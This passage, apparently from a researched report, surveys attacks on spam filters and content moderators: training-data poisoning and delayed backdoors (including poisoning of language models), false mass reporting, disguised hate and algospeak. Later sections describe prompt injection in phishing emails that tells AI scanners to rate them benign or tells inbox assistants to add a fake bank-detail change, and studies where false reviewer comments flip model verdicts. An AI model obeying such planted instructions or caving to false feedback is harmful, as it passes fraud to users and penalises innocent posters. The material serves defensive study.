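The researchers had more success comparing the scores that the old and new models gave to legitimate mail. If one company's messages have moved towards the "spam" end, the overall distribution of scores changes slightly. They measured this change with the Wasserstein metric, which is roughly how far the scores in one distribution would have to move to match the other. The test detected most of the poisoned models without flagging the clean ones. It missed the delayed attack because no current email carried the date that would trigger it. But the experiment doesn't show that the backdoor would still have worked a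 year later, after further retraining.

Securelist also describes weaknesses in the other safeguards. Attackers can get around limits on each internet address by using a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). A golden dataset goes out of date as mail changes.

A filter built on a language model may also be vulnerable through the web pages used in the model's initial training, which someone other than the filter's operator may have collected. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), 250 poisoned documents are enough to put a backdoor into a language model at that stage. The operator could miss these documents even after checking every spam report.

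### False reports on social platforms

Attackers have tried to poison hate-speech classifiers too. In 2016, before Google launched Perspective, users of the message board 4chan began replacing slurs with the names of technology companies. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes this as an attempt to poison Google's model. But Perspective was trained on comments rated by panels of people, so it isn't clear how 4chan posts would have entered its training data.

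False reports are a more direct attack, and they can do damage even if no classifier is trained on them. A platform may respond to a report by sending the post to a human reviewer, applying an automatic penalty or lowering the account's ranking. A false report poisons training data only if the platform also saves it as a label for a future classifier. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) notes that organised mass reporting often targets political figures and is sometimes called "DDoS 2.0", after attacks that overload a website with requests.

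ARTICLE 19's *Serbia*, a joint statement with other press-freedom groups, lists at least 12 coordinated attacks on the Instagram accounts of independent media in Serbia between 8 and 30 January 2026. Meta, which owns Instagram, suspended two photojournalists' accounts after dozens of fake profiles falsely reported them. In other cases, attackers sent an account thousands of fake followers, and Meta automatically suspended it for unusual activity. Meta restored all the accounts after their owners contacted its support staff.

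The exact mechanism is still uncertain. SHARE Foundation's *Instagram Sabotage*, which draws on the testimony of 20 suspended users, found that the link between follower surges and suspensions wasn't consistent. The election-monitoring group CRTA lost its account without a surge, while the youth news site Zoomer had a surge and kept its account. Most of the users eventually reached a human reviewer, who promptly restored their accounts, but almost none got a clear explanation.

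These descriptions suggest that the attackers exploited automatic enforcement. The false reports generally led to suspension before any human review, which came when users complained. No public evidence shows that the false reports were used to train a model.

Attackers can also abuse copyright complaints. In August 2026, the campaign group Repro Uncensored confirmed dozens of cases in which platforms had removed or restricted accounts covering protests in Albania. Most appeared to involve coordinated copyright complaints, according to the group's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution*, and one person who filed them reportedly admitted being paid $1,800 to take down several accounts. Meta acknowledged removing some accounts by mistake but, as the SafeJournalists Network pointed out, did not say how many or whether abusive reports were a cause.

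On Twitter, reports directly affected a ranking algorithm. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), an entry in a public list of software flaws, states that coordinated groups of accounts could lower a target's reputation score by unfollowing, muting, blocking and reporting it, and that people did this in March and April 2023. Twitter replied that it had deliberately let these actions affect ranking and that this was not a security flaw.

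Bursztein warned in 2018 that attackers would turn any feedback system against legitimate users. He advised platforms to check whether reports are authentic and to combine them with other evidence before punishing anyone. He also warned against assuming that the owner of a post bought its fake likes, since attackers sometimes send them to get an innocent user penalised. Meta seems to have made much the same mistake with the fake followers in Serbia. However, hateful posts stay up while a platform checks the reports against them.

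False feedback can also mislead language-model moderators without any retraining. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify social media posts, then showed them a made-up comment, presented as a human reviewer's, that disputed the correct answer. The most elaborate comments, which proposed a different standard for what counts as hateful and gave a false explanation of the post, cut GPT-5.1's accuracy on one dataset from 84% to 63%. Gemini 2.5's fell from 85% to 44% when the comment only proposed a different standard.

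Most of the models were easier to mislead into labeling a harmless post hateful than into labeling a hateful post harmless. On a second dataset, the elaborate comments cut four models' accuracy by an average of 70% on harmless posts and 23% on hateful ones. Instructing the models to resist misleading feedback helped but did not solve the problem.

The attacker in this experiment can give the model feedback as a reviewer would. An ordinary user could do this only if the platform passed the text of a report to the model as feedback. When Lu and colleagues followed the false comment with a neutral request to reconsider, the models did not recover, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by another 9% to 14%.

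## Hate expressed without the words a classifier looks for

A message altered by padding or misspelling still contains hateful words that a human reader can recognize. A writer can also express the same hostility without those words. Cleaning up the text doesn't help then, because there is no disguised word to recover, and the classifier has to infer what the writer means.

### Why hate is easier to rephrase than an advertisement

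An advertisement has to give readers something to act on, such as a product name, a link or a phone number, so a spammer can't remove all of it when rewording the ad. A hateful post only has to make readers think of a group and feel the hostility, and much of that can come from what they already know.

Someone who wants to insult people from a place called X can imply the insult ("people from X belong in a zoo"), rely on a stereotype ("a family from X moved in, so I bought a second lock") or use irony ("another peaceful, law-abiding evening in X"). They can also replace the group's name with an animal emoji or a nickname that only regulars on a forum understand, or post a photograph of a rubbish dump with the caption "People from X would feel at home here". The photograph is harmless by itself, and the caption would be friendly under a picture of a hotel.

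Few of the words in these examples are much more common in hateful posts than in others, so a filter that weighs words separately gets little information from them. Schneider and Goldzycher (2024), in *Building a Benchmark Dataset for Robust German Hate Speech Detection*, point out that "execute" means "carry out" when the object is police orders and "kill" when it is police staff. Even a call to kill police staff isn't hate speech under their definition, because the police are not a protected group, so a classifier needs to know who the target is as well as what the verb means.

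### Testing one ability at a time

A classifier's overall accuracy doesn't show which of these distinctions it can make. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of 29 separate tests, to show this. They chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems catch people who quote abuse to condemn it, so two of the tests cover replies that do this.

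Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, and the other 11 contain harmless texts that closely resemble them. For instance, "I love immigrants" differs by one word from a hateful case. The researchers wrote most cases as templates with a blank for the group, which they filled with each of seven groups. Five people labelled every case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the case and any others made from the same template, which left 3,728 cases.

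At the turn of 2021 the team tested Perspective, another commercial tool called SiftNinja, and two classifiers built on BERT, an early transformer, and trained on Twitter posts. The table gives the share of cases that three of them got right:

| What the text does | Correct label | Two BERT classifiers | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| States hatred of a group outright | Hateful | 89% and 91% | 99% |
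| Implies an insult to a group | Hateful | 71% and 61% | 85% |
| Uses a slur as an insult | Hateful | 60% and 41% | 66% |
| Uses a slur that the group has reclaimed | Not hateful | 40% and 33% | 28% |
| Negates a hateful statement | Not hateful | 13% and 12% | 4% |
| Quotes hate in order to condemn it | Not hateful | 27% and 33% | 16% |
| Praises a group | Not hateful | 22% and 53% | 54% |

Overall, Perspective caught 89.5% of the hateful cases but accepted only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It classified nearly every sentence like "No Muslim deserves to die" as an attack. In a 2017 test by Hosseini and colleagues, the word "not" had similarly barely affected its output. SiftNinja had the opposite fault and caught only 9% of the hateful cases. One of the BERT classifiers was right on 35% of the cases about women, compared with about 70% for each of the other groups, although the sentences differed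 only in the group they named.

Perspective scored 85% on implied insults, but these were easy examples. They name their target, and the average HateCheck case is about nine words long. Röttger and colleagues left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, and they left out images and anything that depends on the surrounding conversation. HateCheck therefore covers little of the indirect hate that is hardest to recognise. The researchers warn that a good score shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness.

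### Current models on the same tests

Language models did not immediately fix these faults. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama-3 misclassified 94% of the HateCheck cases that quote hate to condemn it, and two other open models misclassified 77% and 85%. One of those two, Mistral, also missed 42% of the implied insults.

The best models now get nearly all of HateCheck right. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on four collections of English texts, giving it each collection's definition of hate. GPT-6 Sol had a macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts, of 0.976 on HateCheck and 0.897 on a collection that people wrote to fool classifiers. On two collections of real social media posts, it scored only 0.776 and 0.682.

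Part of the gap probably arises because HateCheck includes only cases with an obvious answer. The cases have also been public for six years, so newer models may have been trained on them. Real posts are more ambiguous, and some of GPT-6 Sol's "errors" may be on posts that the labellers disagreed about.

Giving a model a dataset's definition of hate doesn't reliably bring its decisions closer to the dataset's labels. When Paschalides and colleagues compared models with and without the definition, adding it changed up to 28% of a model's decisions. It significantly improved agreement with the labels in 29% of the comparisons and worsened it in another 29%. An operator therefore can't assume that a more precise policy will make a model's moderation more accurate.

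A model can score well overall and still miss more hate against some groups than others. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current models on HateCheck in September 2026. All four reached a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) of at least 95%. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the difference was 4.4 points.

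On 30 templates, Hy4 missed the version about women but caught others. For 22 of these, it explained the version about women as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, while describing an otherwise identical sentence as an attack on a protected group. These explanations suggest why it missed the hate, though they may not reflect how it reached its decisions. Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap, and it made one model miss more hate against immigrants, whom the definition doesn't name.

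Reclaimed slurs are also still a problem for moderation models. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports that the models tend to rate these slurs as hateful or toxic even when they can identify the use as reclaimed. WildGuard, an open moderation model, flagged every reclaimed example as harmful.

Most of this evidence is in English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) adapted the tests to ten languages but dropped those for reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalent. In the Tagalog tests of *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a later version for Southeast Asia, OpenAI's o3 recognised 97% of direct threats and 88% of implied insults, while a DeepSeek model recognised 71% of the threats and 38% of the insults.

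### Paying people to fool the classifier

A fixed set of tests can't keep up with new ways of expressing hate. One alternative is adversarial data collection, in which people write posts to fool a classifier. Developers then retrain the classifier on those posts and ask the writers to try again.

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, did this for four rounds. They started with a classifier trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 existing datasets, and recruited 20 people to write and check new ones. After the first round, half of each round's entries were minimal edits that changed the correct label, such as replacing "black people" with "the local council". Each round produced about 10,000 entries, and the table shows what share of them the classifier got wrong:

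| Round | Where the writers got their ideas | All entries | Hateful entries | Harmless entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Their own imagination | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | A list of known weaknesses | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | Real hateful posts | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | Real posts about one assigned group | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

The overall rate fell by half, but the rate for hateful entries rose in the third round, when the writers began borrowing from real hate sites. Over the three rounds in which writers recorded the type of hate, the classifier missed 18% of threats but 46% of "animosity", the researchers' term for implicit or subtle abuse.

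These rates can't show exactly how much the classifier improved, because the writers also became more skilled and their instructions changed from round to round. HateCheck, a fixed test, allows a clearer comparison. Accuracy on it rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last, but the list of weaknesses used in round 2 overlapped heavily with what HateCheck tests, which probably inflated the gain. On new entries from the fourth round, the final classifier's macro-F1 was only 0.76.

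The method also depends heavily on who does the writing. In the second round, the classifier did well on new posts by writers whose earlier posts it had trained on, and substantially worse on posts by other writers. It had evidently learned some of the writers' habits along with the signs of hate. The researchers also had to ban fill-in-the-blank sentences, in which only the name of the group changed. Some writers used them to cover many groups and to exploit a known weakness repeatedly, but such sentences are easy to classify once a classifier has trained on many copies of the same pattern. As the entries became subtler, people's agreement about the correct labels fell from a score of 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, where 1 is perfect agreement.

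Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, tried to collect more varied examples at lower cost. Their German dataset, GAHD, contains 10,996 examples, also from four rounds. In the first, annotators invented posts, and 41.3% fooled the classifier. In the second, they checked machine translations of the English entries that Vidgen and colleagues had collected and wrote new posts inspired by them, 34.5% of which fooled the classifier. In the fourth, they edited difficult examples to reverse the correct label, and 37.8% of the edited posts fooled the classifier, compared with 31.3% of their other new posts.

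In the third round, the researchers used existing text instead of invented examples. They ran the classifier on a million sentences from German newspapers, which rarely publish hate speech, and it flagged 8,056 as hateful. People checked 3,227 of these, and only 48 were hate speech. The researchers added the other checked sentences, which were false positives, to the training data as examples of harmless text.

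Training on all of GAHD raised the classifier's macro-F1 by 18 to 20 points on both GAHD's own test set and the German version of HateCheck. Goldzycher and colleagues also tested smaller additions separately, and these show how easily retraining can trade one error for the other:

| Training data | Implied insults caught | Neutral mentions of a group accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets only | 75% | 36% |
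| Plus 800 translated posts, mostly hateful | 98% | 4% |
| Plus 800 newspaper sentences, nearly all harmless | 44% | 81% |
| Plus 800 examples from all four rounds | 78% | 91% |
| Plus all of GAHD's training examples | 90% | 94% |

With the translated posts alone, the classifier caught almost every implied insult, but it also flagged almost every neutral sentence that mentioned a protected group. The mixture did much better on both. But even with the full dataset, detection of hateful posts with swapped letters dropped from 96% to 82%, and performance on ordinary web posts fell slightly.

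Software can help find a classifier's weak points. In *Exploiting Explainability to Design Adversarial Attacks and Evaluate Attack Resilience*, Kumbam, Syed and colleagues (2025) used explanation methods, which estimate how much each part of a text contributed to a classifier's decision. They designed attacks on the parts that mattered most and used the results to propose measures of resilience.

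The idea is the same as in Hotoğlu and colleagues' spam experiments, where picking the right words mattered more than how the attacker altered them. Developers can use the method to check whether a classifier depends too much on a slur or the name of a group. An attacker who can obtain the same explanations learns which words to avoid. The method is less useful for finding implied hate that a classifier already misses, since there may be no influential word to identify.

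### Hostile views in reasonable language

A writer can also present hostility as an ordinary argument. Researchers who study public debate call this "soft hate speech". The text appeals to a value most people share, such as safety or tradition, and makes a claim about a group, but leaves readers to draw the hostile conclusion.

Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) built *SoftHateBench*, a test made of arguments that imply a hateful conclusion without stating it. They extracted conclusions such as "X should be expelled" from existing hateful posts and had language models work backwards to two milder statements that would lead to each one. In their schematic example, the statements are that groups that increase crime harm the community and that X increase crime in our town. The text contains only these two statements, leaving readers to infer that X harm the community and that harmful things need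 controlling.

The researchers made 4,745 of these arguments, about 28 groups, and then two subtler versions of each. One replaced the group's name with a coded reference. The other turned the argument into a natural-sounding post with insinuations and disclaimers. They tested 12 systems on the originals and all three versions. The last row of the table comes from a separate check, in which three trained people looked for a hostile view in a sample of 500 arguments:

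| | Original hateful post | Reasonable-sounding argument | Coded group name | Insinuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateRoBERTa (hate-speech classifier) | 69% | 12% | 4% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (small moderation model) | 71% | 17% | 5% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83% | 36% | 18% | 25% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 70% | 49% | 50% |
| Average of 12 systems | 77% | 44% | 33% | 21% |
| Texts in which people found a hostile view | not tested | 85% | 76% | 64% |

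The older type of classifier failed almost completely, as one would expect if it relied on openly hostile words. GPT-5 mini did much better. It scored 50% on the insinuating posts, but the human checkers accepted only 64% of those posts as soft hate, so even a moderator that agreed with them perfectly would have scored below 100%. Stronger models are now available and may do better.

Su and colleagues argue that the models fail mainly because they don't fill in the unstated steps. When the researchers supplied the first of these steps, one small model, Qwen3-4B, detected 92% of the insinuating posts, up from 23%. This only partly supports their explanation, because the added step is an explicit claim that the group is harmful, so the model no longer has to detect soft hate. The experiment does show that the model detects the hostility once it is spelled out.

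The main test also included no harmless texts, so a moderator that flagged every post about immigration or crime would have scored very well on those topics. Detection was worst for politics and social class, where the hostile texts most resemble ordinary arguments about policy. Wang and Song found the same problem in HateCheck, where Hy4 allowed a claim that more immigrants in government would ruin the country as political commentary.

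Whether a moderator should catch these posts depends on the platform's rules. Su and colleagues deliberately kept their texts within typical policies, which forbid slurs and threats but not unfair generalisations, so a moderator may detect the hostility in such a post and still be correct to leave it up. To remove soft hate, a platform first has to write a rule that separates hostile arguments about a group from legitimate ones about crime or migration, and people will disagree about the distinction.

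### Algospeak

Soft hate avoids offensive words by building an argument. A simpler method is to replace the words. "Algospeak" is the vocabulary that social media users adopt because they expect an algorithm to remove or demote the usual terms. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) distinguishes it from a secret code, which is meant to keep other people out. Users of algospeak want a wide audience to understand them without the software detecting what they mean.

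Much of this substitute wording has nothing to do with hate. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024), a user survey, lists "unalive" for "dead", "seggs" for "sex" and "leg booty" for "LGBT", along with replacements for words about drugs and sex work. People can need these words to discuss a bereavement, their health or their own identity. Fillies and colleagues summarise an earlier interview study in which content creators supplied 70 examples and researchers traced their connection with TikTok's moderation.

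The survey also lists a respelling and a sound-alike for an anti-gay slur. Someone could use either one to abuse a gay person or to describe having been abused. Hateful users do use substitutes, as when 4chan users replaced slurs with the names of technology companies in 2016. Other harmful communities do the same. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes videos that promote eating disorders through altered spellings and pictures of deer and fawns that romanticise frailty. A text filter would miss the pictures.

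A substitute word may get past a filter, but some readers won't understand it. Fillies and colleagues tried to measure this trade-off with 20 false statements about COVID-19. They altered one to five important words in each, using seven methods, which gave 700 versions. They then asked language models whether each version contained misinformation, and separately asked them to restore the original words.

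Code words were the most effective disguise against GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Half the statements escaped detection with an average of fewer than three code words per sentence, compared with between four and five paraphrased words. But code words, like paraphrases, were much harder to understand than misspellings. After a single substitution, the model restored the original word only 40% of the time. Most misspelled words were easy to restore, and with one type of misspelling, the model could still detect more than 80% of the statements even with five words changed.

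These results support the idea of a trade-off, but they can't show where it lies for human readers, because language models were used in place of a human audience. People who share a forum or a sense of humour will understand terms that a model can't interpret, so a phrase can be clear to the group that uses it but obscure to the public. A term may also become widely known, as "unalive" has, and then writers lose few readers by using it.

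Once a term is that well known, an operator can add it to a block list or to the training data. According to the pro-eating-disorder study, users then tend to invent another term to get around the ban, or move the meaning into images and sound. Blocking a substitute also penalises everyone who uses it for harmless reasons. A filter that treats "leg booty" as a sign of abuse would mostly penalise people talking about being gay or transgender, who began using the phrase because they expected a filter to penalise "LGBT".

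## Language models as spam filters and moderators

To stop a trained classifier from penalising the phrase "leg booty", its operator has to find posts that use the phrase harmlessly, label them and retrain the classifier. With a language-model moderator, the operator can add a sentence to the written policy to explain what the phrase means and that it isn't abusive in itself. The change applies from the next post, because the model receives the policy along with the post.

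### From a policy to a verdict

*SingGuard* (2026) describes one such moderator, which receives instructions for the task, the policy, the content to judge and the required form of the answer. If the content were an email reading "Winner! Claim today.", the instructions might be to look for unwanted advertising. The policy might define unwanted advertising and list exceptions, and the required answer might be one word, "spam" or "legitimate". The operator's software adds the email to the other parts and sends everything to the model as a single text, which the model continues with its verdict.

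The weight a language model gives a word depends on the surrounding text. "Claim" can suggest spam after "winner" but be normal in a letter from an insurer. The operator can also give the model the rest of a conversation, which may show whether someone is using a slur or complaining about it.

Some language-model moderators explain their decisions. The model described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) can write a short explanation before giving its verdict, applying the policy to the message and naming the categories of violation. It can also skip the explanation, which makes it fast enough to act as a first filter. Explanations help human reviewers check decisions, but they may not reflect how the model reached them, and Jian and colleagues showed that an attacker can use them to improve the next attempt.

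Other moderators give scores, so the operator still has to choose a threshold. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested a small model called Shieldstral on the rules of the social network Bluesky. The researchers ran it ten times on each post, once for each type of forbidden content, and gave it the whole policy each time. If all ten scores were below 0.5, the post counted as safe. Otherwise, it got the label with the highest score.

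Running a model ten times per post takes a lot of compute, but asking about all the policies at once can make it less accurate. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025), Google's ShieldGemma gave low scores when it applied several policies in one prompt. Its macro-F1 was 0.74 on a test where the moderators averaged 0.92.

Even a single run of a language model takes far more computation than adding up word weights. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) point out that leading moderation models have 7 to 27 billion adjustable weights and write out their answers piece by piece, which is slow. Their own classifier has 0.3 billion weights, answers all its questions in one pass, and is nearly as accurate as the larger models. The moderator in *Iris Content Guard* (2026) saves computation by not reading a policy with each message, so its developers presumably have to retrain it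 when the rules change, as they would an ordinary classifier.

Editing the policy also does not reliably bring a model's decisions into line with it. When Paschalides and colleagues gave language models a dataset's definition of hate, the models' agreement with the dataset's labels worsened as often as it improved.

### Accuracy on real messages

Language models do much better on tidy test sentences than on real posts. GPT-6 Sol's scores showed this gap, and *Towards Safer AI Moderation* found a similar one in four purpose-built moderators. They averaged 0.92 on a machine-written version of HateCheck, but their F1 scores on hateful and ordinary tweets were between 0.53 and 0.66.

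A model made for moderation isn't necessarily better at it than a general-purpose one. *Policy Over Purpose* compared the two kinds on reclaimed slurs and found that neither consistently did better.

Giving a language model a persona can leave its average accuracy almost unchanged. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), researchers asked models to take on different personas before judging posts. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on hate speech was 80.8% without a persona and averaged 81.3% with one. The personas could still have changed verdicts on individual posts, because such changes can cancel out in an average.

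*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), the broadest comparison across languages, tested AI detection on tweets. In every language, fully automatic moderation would either have removed a lot of harmless content or missed a substantial share of the hate. Detection was especially poor in non-European languages. The models also did worse in English than in several other European languages, even though English generally has more training data and tools. To catch about half of the hateful tweets, a platform would have had to act on the 3.2% of all tweets that the models scored highest. Many of the harmless tweets with high scores contained swearing or aggressive language that wasn't aimed at a protected group.

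In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues tested three general-purpose models on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 safe emails. GPT-4o classified 95% of them correctly, Claude Sonnet 4 94% and Grok-3 88%. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

Half of a real inbox isn't phishing, so the researchers also tried a set of 200 emails, of which 20 were phishing. They compared a prompt that listed warning signs with a shorter one that only asked for a verdict:

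| Model | Precision, with list | Recall, with list | Precision, short prompt | Recall, short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 88% | 76% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 100% | 84% | 80% |
| Grok-3 | 34% | 98% | 71% | 65% |

With the list, two-thirds of the emails that Grok-3 flagged were legitimate. With the shorter prompt, Claude and Grok-3 had fewer false positives but missed more phishing, as they would with a higher threshold. An operator who rewords a prompt can therefore shift the balance between the two errors unintentionally. The figures are rough, and some can't come from a single run, since GPT-4o's recall of 87.5% would mean catching 17.5 of the 20 emails.

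The models wrongly flagged more legitimate emails when Hasan and colleagues translated the emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Claude's false-positive rate rose from 2.4% in English to an average of 24.1% in translation, Grok-3's from 24.1% to 43.3%, and GPT-4o's from 10.0% to 13.7%. Part of the increase may come from the translations, because machine translation can produce awkward wording and two of the study's three prompts listed bad grammar as a warning sign. The test included only nine phishing emails per language, too few to show whether the models also missed more phishing.

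### Orders hidden in the evidence

If an email contains a sentence telling a naive Bayes filter to approve it, the filter looks up each word and multiplies the ratios, as it would for any other text. A language model receives the policy and the email in the same input, both in ordinary language, so the email's writer can try to add instructions to the policy, an attack called prompt injection. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* compares it to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website runs as a database command.

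Operators normally mark which part of the input is theirs, and developers train models to give that part priority. When *Iris Content Guard* tested general-purpose models for comparison, it put the policy in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. It also repeated the task next to the conversation under review, to help the models tell the conversation from the instructions. But models learn to respect such boundaries from examples, and nothing in the software enforces them. Sublime Security says there is currently no complete technical solution to this problem.

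An injected instruction is meant to replace the model's judgement, whereas padding makes a message look more innocent and so can mislead even a model that follows only its operator's instructions.

Hasan and colleagues measured how often injected instructions worked. They first had GPT-4o rewrite 189 phishing emails in polished business language. They then added six different instructions to each rewritten email, all meant to get a "safe" verdict. Separately, they added one of the instructions to the 1,000 original phishing emails. The table shows the share of emails that each model passed as safe:

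| Model | Rewritten, no instruction | Rewritten, with an instruction | Original, with an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Grok-3 | 0% | 1.6% | 12.3% |

Fraudulent emails rewritten in good grammar were more likely to get past GPT-4o and Claude than the same emails with an added instruction telling the scanner what to conclude. This is likely because legitimate emails don't contain such instructions, so the instruction is itself a sign of fraud.

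Grok-3's 12.3% is the only high figure for injection, but it is hard to interpret because the researchers don't report how many of the 1,000 original emails Grok-3 missed before they added the instructions. Some of the 12.3% may be ordinary errors. The instructions were also short and obvious, so a more careful attacker might do better.

### What attackers have sent

SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, based on a report by the security company StrongestLayer, describes a malicious email sent on 6 September 2025 that posed as an invoice from the travel site Booking.com. Hidden text instructed any language model reading the email to classify it as benign, and supplied a ready-made assessment that rated the risk as low. The email also contained irrelevant comments in several languages, probably to confuse language detection. Its attachment exploited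 a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022.

The instruction in the email is unmistakable, which is good evidence that attackers now write text for AI scanners to read. SC Media says the attackers used it "to bypass" such scanners but gives no example of a scanner that let the email through.

Most of what companies report as prompt injection contains no instructions. In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime Security described two typical cases. A fake cloud storage warning contained hidden text from a real Adidas newsletter, and a fake health insurance message contained a hidden passage of fiction. Sublime calls this "indirect prompt injection", but spammers used the same hidden padding against older filters. Bertiger and Wescott say that the kind of injection that makes headlines, with text containing instructions for the model, is less than 1% of what they see, apparently meaning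 1% of injection cases, not all email.

Sublime's system caught both emails. It flagged the first partly because of its suspicious links and unfamiliar sender, and it flagged the irrelevant story in the second as an attempt to evade filters. Wescott told the news site IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" distinct examples of the method in a single week. "We did not see it work," he said, although he could imagine cases where it would. He was talking about filler, so his remark doesn't show whether instructions work.

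Other reports also describe padding as an attack on AI. The million phishing emails that Barracuda counted in 2026 contained hidden filler, and Underhill (2026), in *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting*, presents the filler as a way to manipulate AI-powered email security. Adding up reports of "prompt injection" or "attacks on AI" therefore greatly overstates the number of emails that try to give a model instructions.

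In June 2026, Sublime found a case closer to real injection. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes emails with a fake document link, sent from hijacked business accounts. The emails had a long blank space followed by text that imitated information from a web browser, written as if an AI model were describing its own work. Scholten and Filar think the aim was to make a scanner mistake the text for its own reasoning and overlook the link. However, the text contains no request for a "safe" verdict, and they mention other possible purposes, such as a tracking code. Sublime's scanner flagged the emails as malicious.

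Microsoft's search for invisible instructions suggests that they are rare, at least in one form. The search looked for a block of invisible characters that phishing senders began putting inside words such as "funding" in February 2026. Before then, it was finding thousands of messages a day. Microsoft says that once it had excluded the three flag emojis, most of the remaining messages came from email security systems, mailbox providers, and researchers who were testing or forwarding such text. The search would have missed instructions hidden in other ways, such as in tiny or colour-matched type.

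Attackers have also tried to influence AI systems that check advertisements. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a web page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount. Hidden text on the page told an AI reviewer to approve it. The report's heading calls this the first real-world "bypass" of an AI ad review, but the researchers later say they know of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an ad checker in use.

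### Instructions for the assistant instead of the filter

The hidden instructions in the email that Barracuda reported on 7 October 2026 had a different target, the AI assistant that summarises the recipient's inbox (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might describe it as legitimate or urgent and prompt them to open it.

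The email relied on older methods to get past the filter. It came from a public-sector domain, its sender and recipient addresses were the same, and its attachment had a password, which stops many scanners from checking its contents. So a filter can block an email like this without reading the hidden text, but one that gets through can still mislead the assistant. Barracuda did not say how many such emails it had found or whether any assistant had followed the instructions.

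An assistant may be a more attractive target than a filter because it can do more damage. In another email that Barracuda described, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake task to its summary. The task was to change a supplier's bank details. Sublime Security lists a report from later that month on an invoice fraud campaign aimed at email assistants.

Most of these reports come from companies that sell email security, which have a reason to make a new threat look serious and their own product look effective. These companies also mainly see the attacks they catch. If an email's hidden instructions worked, the scanner would mark it as safe, and the company might learn of it only if the recipient complained. The reports are reliable evidence that attackers are trying this and that one or two companies' systems caught particular examples, but they can't show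 how often such attempts succeed.

### Verdicts that change when somebody objects

Text can also sway a model without containing instructions. In the August 2026 study, Lu and colleagues did this with made-up reviewers' comments. Each comment appeared alongside the model's own first verdict and claimed that a trained human annotator had chosen the opposite label.

Some comments only disagreed, while others added a false explanation of the post, a rule that made the definition of hate stricter or looser, or both. Linguists wrote the rules, and GPT-5.1 drafted the explanations. People then checked that the explanations were relevant and plausible.

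The table shows results for six models on a collection of social media posts involving stereotypes. The last three columns give the percentage fall in the number of correct verdicts, which is roughly the share that the comment reversed:

| Model | Accuracy before any comment | All posts, simple disagreement | Hateful posts, rule and explanation | Harmless posts, rule and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
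| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 4% | 28% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85% | 24% | 28% | 51% |
| Claude 4.5 | 86% | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 31% | 55% | 90% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78% | 5% | 8% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 67% | 99% | 89% |

GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 were about equally accurate at the start, but simple disagreement led Claude to reverse about half of its correct verdicts and GPT-5.1 to reverse only 4%. An operator who compared only their ordinary accuracy would miss this difference.

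A larger model wasn't safer either. Among three sizes of Qwen3.5, the largest was the most accurate before the comments were added, at 79%, and the least accurate with the most elaborate comments, at 20%. The smallest was still 43% accurate with those comments, but only because it labeled nearly everything hateful.

Honest corrections help, so it would be a mistake to make a moderator ignore reviewers altogether. When Lu and colleagues used the same kinds of comment to argue for the right label, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 76% to as much as 97%, whereas the false versions lowered it to as little as 22%. The model evidently relied heavily on the reviewer's comments and was poor at distinguishing correct ones from false ones.

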